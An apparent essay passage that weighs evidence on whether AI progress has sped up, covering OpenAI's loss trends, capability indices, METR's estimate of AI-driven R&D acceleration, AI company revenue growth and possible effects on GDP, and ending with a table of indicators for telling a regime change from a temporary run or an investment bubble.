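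The cause is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of accumulated research at once. The published figures fit this explanation. At the pre-break rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which came out less than four months apart. The line before the break therefore describes an early drop followed by very little progress, and catching up after a stall would look steep.

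Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also partly support this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling beforehand. The two companies use different test data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

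The next models should help show whether the recent speedup is a catch-up or a feedback loop. A catch-up should slow down once the backlog of ideas runs out, while a feedback loop should keep the loss falling quickly. At the pace since February, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace.

Broader measures don't show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Techkoll reports that neither it nor METR's own index changed trend when OpenAI's loss did. One reason is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov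 finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the capability of openly available models at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the open-model frontier.

The ECI does have an earlier break. Epoch AI fitted straight lines, lines with a break, and curves to four measures of capability. It found that three of them accelerated around the time of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

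A more recent acceleration, which METR studied in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is more relevant to a feedback loop. METR's main estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

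The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and led the industry afterwards, so the industry itself did not speed up twice. Both accelerations could come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak.

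This is a strong objection to interpreting two breaks as a rising curve, though it doesn't show that AI contributed nothing in 2025. If the cause was a one-time change in training method, each company's progress should continue at its new rate, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, both companies should accelerate again.

### From capability to revenue and output

Revenue is closer to output than benchmark scores are, because customers pay for what they find useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

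As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, a total's growth rate can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows 10-fold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Further acceleration depends on the faster company keeping up its pace once it is large.

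Even a break in AI progress might barely affect GDP, because weak links and slow adoption limit how quickly better AI raises output. Suppose AI will eventually raise output 2.5-fold over 30 years, with 10 years needed for AI to improve and 20 for firms to adopt it. The gain adds 3.1% a year to output. If AI progress doubles in speed, the total falls to 25 years and the gain adds 3.7% a year. If adoption also doubled in speed, the gain would add 6.3% a year.

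The series also measure a narrow part of the economy. OpenAI's loss figures come from predicting its own code, and METR's tasks are largely software. We would expect faster progress in these areas early in a feedback loop, but we can infer little from it about how soon machines will rewire buildings or care for patients.

The indicators are most useful together, because different explanations predict different patterns. In the table, a heavy-tailed run means several unusually good years with no change in the underlying growth process, and a bubble means investment based on expectations that turn out to be wrong.

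| Indicator | Regime change | Heavy-tailed run | Investment bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Progress stays fast or accelerates again as AI does more research | A burst, then a return to the old pace | Progress may continue but falls short of what investors expected |
| AI revenue | Keeps growing and covers the cost of the capital | Grows quickly for a few years, then slows | Fails to cover the cost of the capital |
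| AI investment | Stays high because earnings pay for it | Rises with good results, then falls back | Rises ahead of earnings, then collapses |
| Capital's share of income | Keeps rising as machines replace workers | Rises temporarily with profits | Falls when firms' losses appear |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise if people expect widely shared gains, but may fall otherwise | Change little | May rise while firms borrow to build, then fall |
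| Productivity growth after construction slows | Stays high | Returns to its old average | Falls back, perhaps with a recession |
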